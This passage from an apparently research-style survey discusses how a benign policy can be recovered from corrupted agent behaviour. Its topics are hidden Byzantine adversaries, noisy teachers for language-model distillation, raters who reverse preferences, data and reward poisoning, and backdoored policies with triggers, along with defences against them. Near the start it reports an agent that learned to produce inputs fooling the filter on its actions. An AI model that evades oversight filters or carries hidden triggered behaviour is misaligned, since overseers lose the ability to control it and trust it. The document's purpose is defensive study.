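The first and last rows differ when a modification depends on the action the agent just picked. If a supervisor changes "forward" to "back" on a wet ramp but lets the cart wait, a learner that optimises total reward will learn to wait. The second version of Sarsa will keep picking "forward" if a successful forward move is worth more than waiting, because it values the move as though the cart would execute it. Langlois and Everitt prove that simple tabular versions of Q-learning and Sarsa converge to these objectives under standard conditions, although the last objective may have no solution.

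Ignoring modifications can be useful when a supervisor intervenes only during training, because designers don't want the agent to rely on the supervisor or learn to evade it. In one earlier experiment, an agent learned to produce inputs that fooled the filter on its actions. But an agent that ignores modifications also won't learn to avoid damaging its own motors.

The training method also affects what an observer would learn by recovering the benign policy. Removing the corruption from a Q-learner's behaviour reveals the best route for a building with no adversary, whereas an agent trained with evolution strategies under the same attack has a benign route that already allows for the adversary.

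### Does memory make an adversary more dangerous?

Memory does not always help the adversary. *Online Security Learning in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems under Hidden Byzantine Attacks* considers a hidden group of agents that can overwrite their own part of a team's planned action. The paper proves that if the team's policy has no memory, an adversary without memory can push the team's return as low as one that remembers everything, though it may still need to know the step number and the planned action. We can see why by working backwards from the last step, where the most harmful overwrite depends only on the current state and planned action. Once that overwrite is settled, the same is true of the step before, and so on back to the start. The argument also works for an adversary that replaces actions at a fixed rate.

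The result holds under two conditions. First, no constraint may link the adversary's choices across steps. With a limit of one replacement per episode, for example, the adversary would have to remember whether it had already made its replacement. Second, the team must be memoryless. If a cart slows down for the rest of the episode after a collision, two histories that end in the same place, one with a collision and one without, require different attacks.

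This equivalence concerns the lowest possible return. It doesn't carry over to identifying the benign policy, because the adversary's memory can change which benign policies fit the observations even when it can't lower the return any further. Consider a sorting machine that sends every parcel left or right and is always in the same state. An observer sees it choose right 10 per cent of the time after a left and 40 per cent of the time after a right. If the benign policy has no memory, the adversary must have some. With a cap of 0.4, the ceiling from the mixture formula applies after each history separately, so the benign policy goes right at most 0.1/0.6, or 16.7 per cent, of the time. An observer who kept only the totals would see the machine go right one time in seven, which fits an adversary without memory and raises the limit to 23.8 per cent.

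An adversary can also hide how much harm it could do. For example, two robots might carry a load together, with the leader choosing the left or right corridor. An attacker controls the other robot, which could drop the load in one corridor but not in the other, where a rail prevents it. The leader doesn't know which corridor is which. If the other robot behaves well in every episode, each delivery earns 1 and the leader never finds out. A leader that picks a corridor at random uses the dangerous one half the time. The paper on hidden Byzantine attacks proves that for any algorithm there are two tasks that produce identical observations, and in at least one of them the expected total shortfall in worst-case return is at least K/2 over K episodes.

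The bound for the paper's own learner therefore has two parts. The first is of order H²S√(AK), for S states and A joint actions, and its average per episode shrinks to zero. The second is the response gap, which is the total difference between the returns the adversary allowed and the lowest it could have forced. If the adversary always does its worst, this gap is zero and the learner's policies become secure. The learner achieves this without identifying which agents are compromised, but its planning step may take too long to compute in practice.

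### Is worst-case choice too cautious?

A common objection to worst-case policies is that they give up too much reward when there is no corruption. Zhang and colleagues raise this objection to robust control, whose policies are often suboptimal in an uncorrupted environment. The cart that takes the corridor has the same problem, because it earns 8 without an adversary when it could have earned 10.

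In Banihashem and colleagues' one-state example, the defence reduces the learner's loss under attack from 7 to about 2.7. If there is no attack and the best action really is the one worth 10, a learner that sets its limit on the margin too high still splits its choices between that action and the one worth 9, and loses 0.5. If those were the only two possibilities, using the defence would lower the expected loss whenever the chance of an attack was above about 10 per cent.

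Some of the excess caution comes from maximising the lowest return, since a candidate under which every policy does badly can then determine the choice. Suppose that, in the earlier delivery example, a customer in the hall pays only 2 for a parcel delivered there and 1 for a parcel on the ramp. To maximise its guaranteed return, the cart should wait a quarter of the time and go back three quarters of the time. That guarantees 1.75, but falls 8.25 short of the best policy's return if the customer is at the dock. To minimise its largest possible shortfall, the cart should go forward half the time and wait half the time, which keeps the shortfall to at most 1.5. Banihashem and colleagues suggest studying this kind of objective. They also suggest giving the learner prior beliefs about the attacker and the true reward, so that it can rule out implausible candidates. That would make the learner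 less cautious, but its guarantee would then depend on those beliefs being right.

A learner also need not decide beforehand how cautious to be. With no corruption, Wei and colleagues' bound falls to √T, the usual rate for an ordinary learner, and Zhang and colleagues say that their method also learns as well as standard ones when the data is clean. These learners can adapt because they see rewards over many episodes. An observer who has a record of behaviour but no rewards can't use this approach to test how much caution is necessary. Even a learner that sees rewards can't tell from a long run of good episodes whether an adversary is absent or holding back.

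## Controlled experiments: corrupted teachers, unreliable raters and hidden triggers

An experimenter can choose a benign policy, corrupt it, and check how much of it a learner recovers. Sriraman and colleagues did this with NAIL, their method for learning from live queries when the corruption is known.

### Adding 31 numbers with an unreliable teacher

In one test, a small language model learns to add 31 numbers, each from 0 to 6, and give the remainder after dividing by 7. It writes the running total after each number, also as a remainder, so an episode has 31 steps. The benign policy is a trained network that gets almost every sum right. At each step, the corrupted teacher replaces the benign digit with probability η = 0.2, using a digit drawn uniformly at random from 0 to 6. On average, one replacement in seven is still correct, so a wrong digit appears with probability 0.2 × 6/7 = 0.171.

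After its first wrong digit, the teacher stops adding and writes random digits until the end of the sum. Sriraman and colleagues chose this rule, which they call pessimistic, to imitate long chains of reasoning in which one early mistake makes the rest worthless. The rule makes recorded demonstrations almost useless. Only 0.829^31 of them, or about 0.3 per cent, contain no error, roughly 8,800 of the 3 million sums in the training set. On average, the teacher writes about 5 correct digits before its first error.

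They compared five methods. Plain copying trains the student on recorded demonstrations. In the other four the student writes its own answer, and the teacher gives feedback on each step. Two of these are versions of on-policy distillation (OPD), in which the student picks each digit at random according to its current probabilities. The other two are versions of NAIL, in which the student always writes its most likely digit. OPD and NAIL each have a forward and a reverse version, which measure the gap between the student's probabilities p and the teacher's probabilities μ differently:

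forward: Σ μ(a) · log(μ(a)/p(a))

reverse: Σ p(a) · log(p(a)/μ(a))

The forward version needs only a sample reply from the teacher. The reverse version samples an answer from the student and needs its probability under the teacher's policy, which a live query normally doesn't provide.

| Method | No added noise (η = 0) | η = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain copying | Learned fastest | Learned nothing |
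| OPD, forward | Stayed near chance | Learned nothing |
| OPD, reverse | Learned | Learned nothing |
| NAIL, forward | Perfect accuracy | Perfect accuracy |
| NAIL, reverse | Perfect accuracy, but more slowly | Perfect accuracy |

The failures at η = 0.2 lasted for more than a million interactions with the teacher, and the results hardly varied across three random seeds. But the test's design favours NAIL. The rule about mistakes applies to the student's digits too, so even a teacher with no added noise replies at random once the student has made an error. A student that samples its digits makes many errors early in training and then gets little useful feedback on the rest of the sum, which is why forward OPD failed even at η = 0.

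The rule also violates an assumption of the theorem for unknown corruption, which requires a deterministic benign policy. The mixture formula still holds if the state includes whether an error has occurred, but the benign policy then writes random digits in every state after an error. If it instead kept adding from the wrong digit, which would be more natural, about 83 per cent of recorded steps would show a correct addition, and plain copying would presumably do much better.

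Sriraman and colleagues also simplified the algorithm for the experiments. They trained the student by gradient descent on a loss that compared it with the teacher directly, without first adding the known noise to the student's policy. A student that minimised this loss perfectly would reproduce the teacher's noise, giving the right digit a probability of 0.829 and each of the others 0.029. It would get every sum right only if it always wrote its most likely digit. The test therefore relies on the benign action being the most common one, as NAILGUN does, though nobody ran NAILGUN itself.

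Further runs varied the length of the sum from 3 to 31 numbers and the noise from 0 to 0.2. Both versions of NAIL remained stable throughout, while plain copying got worse as sums became longer and noisier. At some intermediate settings, though, a little noise helped plain copying, possibly because the student saw how the teacher acts in unusual states, an effect that DART produces on purpose.

### A teacher that gets every problem wrong

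The other test uses GSM8K, a set of school mathematics word problems. The teacher is the 1-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3, and the student is the 270-million-parameter version. Sriraman and colleagues corrupted the teacher by raising its temperature, a setting that makes a language model's choices more random, instead of replacing its words. At temperature 1 the teacher solved 59.89 per cent of the test problems. At temperature 4 it solved none, and its answers often turned into strings of random characters. The student solved 9.09 per cent before training.

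At temperature 1, the two forward versions raised the student's score to about 40 per cent, and the reverse versions did slightly worse. All four clearly outperformed plain copying. At temperature 4, plain copying and both versions of OPD ended at zero. Sriraman and colleagues give conflicting accounts of NAIL at this temperature. They write in the main text that only the reverse version learned anything, but in an appendix that both versions kept improving and overtook the untrained student. They ran three seeds.

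A student can learn from a teacher whose answers are always wrong if the teacher still gives the right word the highest probability at every step. Raising the temperature to t replaces each probability p by a number proportional to p^(1/t), which makes the probabilities more equal but keeps their order. Suppose the right next word has a probability of 0.99 at temperature 1, and 10,000 other words share the remaining 0.01 equally. At temperature 4, the right word's probability falls to 0.3 per cent, so an answer with hundreds of words will almost certainly go wrong, but the right word is still about 32 times as likely as any other.

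The reverse version may have had an advantage because it looks up the teacher's probability for a word directly, so it picks up the factor of 32 immediately. In this example, the forward version would encounter the right word in only about one reply in 300.

The amount of corruption that a higher temperature introduces depends on how sure the teacher is, so it isn't equivalent to noise at a fixed rate. If the teacher is choosing between two words with probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01, a temperature of 4 changes them to 0.76 and 0.24, which requires a corruption rate of at least 23 per cent in the mixture formula. If the two words are equally likely, the temperature changes nothing and the rate can be zero. Even the uncorrupted teacher, at temperature 1, is stochastic and gets four problems in ten wrong, so the test doesn't satisfy the assumptions of the theorem for deterministic policies.

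### Raters who reverse their answers and raters who guess

In both of these tests the corruption is random. An adversary that follows a consistent rule can give a learner more usable information. Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, study a learner that infers a reward from people's comparisons of pairs of trajectories. Some raters are honest, some answer at random, and some consistently prefer the worse trajectory. The learner's data show which rater made each comparison, but not which type of rater that person is.

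Their method, TriTrust-PBRL, gives each rater k a trust value α_k (unrelated to the cap α) and learns it together with the reward R. The model assumes that rater k prefers trajectory i to trajectory j with probability

σ(α_k · (R(i) − R(j))), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

A positive value means the rater tends to prefer the better trajectory. A value near zero gives the rater little influence. If the value is negative, the learner reverses the rater's answers and uses them as evidence.

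If the reward and all the trust values in the formula change sign, every probability stays the same, so a crowd of honest raters cannot be distinguished from a crowd of liars with the opposite goal, however many comparisons are collected. Hosseini and colleagues resolve this ambiguity by majority. They start the learner with a reward of zero everywhere and equal trust in every rater, so the larger group determines the direction in which the reward first moves. The trust values then separate and reinforce that direction.

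They checked this in simulations with no policy, where each rater compared a separate set of 256 pairs of trajectories. With three honest raters and one who reversed every preference, the learner found the right reward in all 200 runs, and trust averaged about 0.84 for the honest raters and −0.84 for the one who reversed them. Starting from a large random reward cut the success rate to 36 per cent, because the learner often settled on the wrong direction before it had learned anything from the raters.

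With ten raters, the learner succeeded in about 99 per cent of runs if honest raters outnumbered adversarial ones. It did no better than chance when the two groups were equal in size, and got the reward backwards when adversarial raters outnumbered honest ones. Raters who answered at random had little effect on this threshold, so honest raters didn't need to be a majority of all the raters.

Hosseini and colleagues also tested a rater who behaves adversarially at random times. The learner still found the right reward in every run, but the rater's trust value ended up near zero or slightly above it, as the formula implies. Let u be the probability that an honest rater prefers trajectory i. A rater who reverses a random half of their preferences prefers i with probability 0.5u + 0.5(1 − u) = 0.5, whatever the reward, so inverting their preferences reveals nothing about it. If the rater reverses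 only a quarter, the probability is 0.25 + 0.5u, which is above 0.5 whenever u is, so a small positive trust value is right.

A rater who is always wrong is therefore as informative as one who is always right, once the learner knows which is which. Hosseini and colleagues found some evidence of this when they trained policies. On a simulated walking task with 500 comparisons in total, a crowd of two honest raters, two random ones and one adversary led to a return of 533. Replacing the adversary with a third random rater lowered the return to 263. In three of four such pairs of crowds, the adversary was more useful than the random rater, but the advantage had disappeared by 3,000 comparisons. These runs used five seeds.

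The main policy tests used three honest raters and one adversary, with ten seeds. On a task where a robot arm sweeps an object into a hole, the new method succeeded about 85 per cent of the time, compared with 100 per cent for a learner that saw the true reward. PEBBLE, a standard method that trusts all raters equally, stayed near zero, and RIME, which filters out suspicious comparisons, reached about half the new method's rate. On a simulated running task, the new method earned about 800, while no rival earned more than 570. The gaps were much smaller when a random rater replaced the adversary. Hosseini and colleagues acknowledge that RIME targets individual bad comparisons, not raters who reverse every comparison, so the adversarial test was outside its intended use.

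The identifiability theorem doesn't cover these policy runs, because it requires comparisons that link the raters to one another, and here no two raters judged the same pair. The runs worked because one neural network represented the reward for everyone, so what it learned from one rater's comparisons also affected its predictions for the other raters' comparisons.

The advantage of structured corruption disappears if the adversary knows how the learner works. It could reverse half its answers at random, so that they give the learner no information, or recruit enough allies to outnumber the honest raters. The method also assumes that each rater is equally reliable on every trajectory. A rater who was honest about most trajectories but lied about a few important ones would probably get a positive trust value.

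### Random and adversarial changes to recorded data

In offline reinforcement learning, the learner has only a fixed set of past steps and their rewards, so it has no one to question, and an adversary can choose the changes that do the most damage. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2024) compared random and adversarial corruption of such data in *Uncertainty-based Offline Variational Bayesian Reinforcement Learning for Robustness under Diverse Data Corruptions*. They altered 30 per cent of the data for three simulated robots, trained eight algorithms on it and tested the resulting policies without corruption. The random corruption added noise. The adversarial corruption reversed the sign of rewards and changed actions, states and next states using an attack guided by a previously trained estimate of each action's value.

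All eight algorithms scored lower on average under adversarial corruption. The best, Yang and colleagues' own TRACER, dropped from 61.1 to 58.1, while IQL, a widely used offline method, dropped from 43.6 to 33.1. The scores behind these averages differed widely depending on which part of the data was corrupt, as this table shows for three of the algorithms. Each figure is the mean of the published scores for the three robots.

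| Corrupt part of the data | Plain copying: random / adversarial | IQL: random / adversarial | TRACER: random / adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions | 25.7 / 11.6 | 63.3 / 31.0 | 74.1 / 56.6 |
| States | 21.5 / 22.9 | 33.5 / 34.4 | 43.2 / 57.1 |
| Rewards | 23.8 / 23.8 | 59.1 / 57.8 | 70.4 / 65.0 |
| Next states | 23.8 / 23.8 | 18.6 / 9.3 | 56.5 / 53.8 |

The row for actions is the closest to the problem of recovering a benign policy. Plain copying ignores rewards and next states, so its score of 23.8 in the last two rows is the same as its score on clean data. Random changes to the actions did not lower that score, but adversarial changes halved it. This is likely because random errors in opposite directions cancel out when a learner averages over many similar states, whereas an adversary can push all the actions in a harmful direction.

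For states, the order is reversed. On a two-legged walking robot, TRACER scored 32.7 with random noise in the states and 70.0 with adversarial changes. Yang and colleagues chose the adversarial changes to mislead an earlier value estimate, which doesn't guarantee the worst result for every learner, and the changes may have done less damage to the learner they tested. They also used only four seeds, and some scores varied a great deal between them.

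TRACER gives less weight to data for which its value estimates are uncertain. In batches of 32 clean and 32 corrupt records, the corrupt records more often had the higher average uncertainty as training went on. This helps a learner reduce the damage, but an average over 32 records doesn't show which individual actions came from an adversary.

The data came from an agent that was still learning, so the policies behind it were not very good. TRACER scored far above plain copying because it used the rewards to improve on the recorded behaviour. A better score therefore doesn't mean that an algorithm recovered the policy behind the data.

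### Practising against an attacker

A learner can also train against attacks before it encounters one. Sasnauskas, Yalın and Radanović (2026), in *Robust In-Context Reinforcement Learning Under Reward Poisoning Attacks*, start with a transformer that has learned to solve many related tasks. On a new task, it uses the record of its own actions and rewards to choose the next action, without any change to its weights. An attacker who falsifies rewards in this record can mislead it even after training has ended.

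Sasnauskas and colleagues trained the transformer and a population of attackers together, on 200 tasks at once. Each attacker learned to lower the transformer's true return, and the transformer learned to predict the best action from the falsified record. The simplest test had five actions with unknown average rewards and ran for 500 steps, with an attacker altering the reward in 40 per cent of those steps. The table shows the total reward lost compared with always taking the best action, averaged over ten runs.

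| Learner | Attacker trained against the new method | Random attack | No attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer with attack training | 24.2 | 38.7 | 13.0 |
| The same transformer without it | 63.6 | 37.2 | 11.5 |
| Robust upper confidence bound | 86.0 | 31.8 | 15.8 |
| Thompson sampling | 106.3 | 34.2 | 8.7 |

The last two rows are conventional algorithms for repeated one-step decisions. The robust one discards extreme rewards before averaging. The new method lost far less than any of the others against the trained attacker, but did slightly worse than they did against the random attack, in which the attacker drew a fixed change for each action at the start and kept to it. The transformer seems to have learned from attack training which falsifications to expect, and the random attack didn't fit that pattern.

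A stronger attacker that adapted to the record of the learner's past actions raised the new method's loss to 88.1, about the same as for the conventional algorithms. Training against adaptive attackers reduced that loss to 37.1 but increased the loss without any attack to 21.3. Sasnauskas and colleagues conclude that designers should choose which class of attacks to train against according to what they expect in practice.

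The transformer learned to handle falsified rewards, but its training also requires someone to supply the best action for every task. When the experimenters replaced 30 per cent of these actions with the second-best one, the loss against the trained attacker rose from 24.2 to 41.2.

### Policies that misbehave only when triggered

A backdoored policy misbehaves only in rare triggered states, so someone could observe it for a long time without learning what it does in them. Defenders can usually do more than observe, because they have the policy itself and can control its input.

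Bharti and colleagues introduced a defence of this kind in 2022. As *Mitigating Deep Reinforcement Learning Backdoors in the Neural Activation Space* (2024) describes it, the defender collects states known to be clean and finds the directions in which they vary. Before each new state reaches the policy, the defender removes everything outside those directions. Suppose one of the cart's sensors always reads zero in clean runs, and the trigger is a nonzero reading from that sensor. The defence sets the reading back to zero, so the policy acts as it would have without the trigger.

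The defender needs to know that the backdoored policy matches the benign one on clean states, but doesn't need to know the benign policy itself. In the 2024 tests with 32,768 clean samples, keeping 20,000 directions disabled a simple trigger and preserved the agent's performance. The defence failed against a trigger made up of features that also occur in clean states, because those features lie within the directions it keeps. It would also fail if the supposedly clean samples contained the trigger.

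*ORAN-DEFEND* (2026) applies a similar defence to programs that control mobile phone networks. The defender runs the program in a trusted test cell to collect clean states, 2,048 by default. The paper reports 100 per cent recovery with 2,048 states and with only eight. This is possible only if the clean states vary in few directions, since eight states can't span more than eight. The 2024 tests kept 20,000 directions, which takes at least 20,000 samples. The guarantee in *ORAN-DEFEND* assumes that the trigger lies entirely outside the clean directions, a condition that failed in the 2024 tests.

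Filtering the input is also unlikely to help if the trigger is a real event in the environment. *PolicyCleanse* (2022) studies competitive games in which a particular sequence of opponent moves triggers the bad behaviour. Each move may look ordinary, and filtering it out would hide the true state of the game from the agent. The paper combines a method for detecting these backdoors with one for reducing their effect, and describes the results as effective and robust.

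*Plan2Cleanse* (2026) uses trial games instead of clean data. It searches, in as few games as possible, for sequences of opposing moves that make the agent do badly. When it finds one, it plans the agent's next moves to get the highest return, without changing the original policy's weights. *PolicyGuard* (2026) and *BehaviorGuard* (2026) also propose defences that operate while the agent is acting.

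Planning for return can repair an agent without recovering its benign policy. A benign game player may have a weakness that no one planted, and a search for moves that make it do badly could find that weakness instead of a backdoor. The resulting plan might then outperform the benign policy. That helps if the aim is to win, but it would mislead someone who wanted to know what the designers intended. The defender must also be able to measure the return, whereas filtering the input requires only clean states.

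### Testing with a known benign policy

Experimenters who know the benign policy can measure errors that no one could detect from the corrupted behaviour alone. One clear failure shows that a method is unreliable under the test conditions, as plain copying was in the addition task. A success is harder to interpret because it can depend on which benign policy the experimenters chose.

In the rater study, Hosseini and colleagues' learner scored 100 per cent with three honest raters and one adversary, and 0 with one honest rater and three adversaries. But the two groups give exactly the same answers if the true reward in the second has the opposite sign to that in the first. The learner did the same thing in both tests, and its scores differed because the experimenters had picked a different reward as the true one.

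The same could happen with the cart on the ramp, whose observed behaviour fits both "always forward" and the hesitant policy. A method that always returned the most common action would pass a test that started with "always forward" and fail one that started with the hesitant policy. Running both tests would reveal more than either alone, since a sound method should report that it can't distinguish the two policies.

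Sriraman, Hosseini, Yang, Sasnauskas and their colleagues all added the corruption themselves, to simulated tasks or standard benchmarks. Their results provide no evidence of how often a deployed system's errors stay below a known cap, or how often honest raters outnumber adversarial ones outside the laboratory. None of them recovered a deployed system's benign policy and then confirmed independently that it was the right one.
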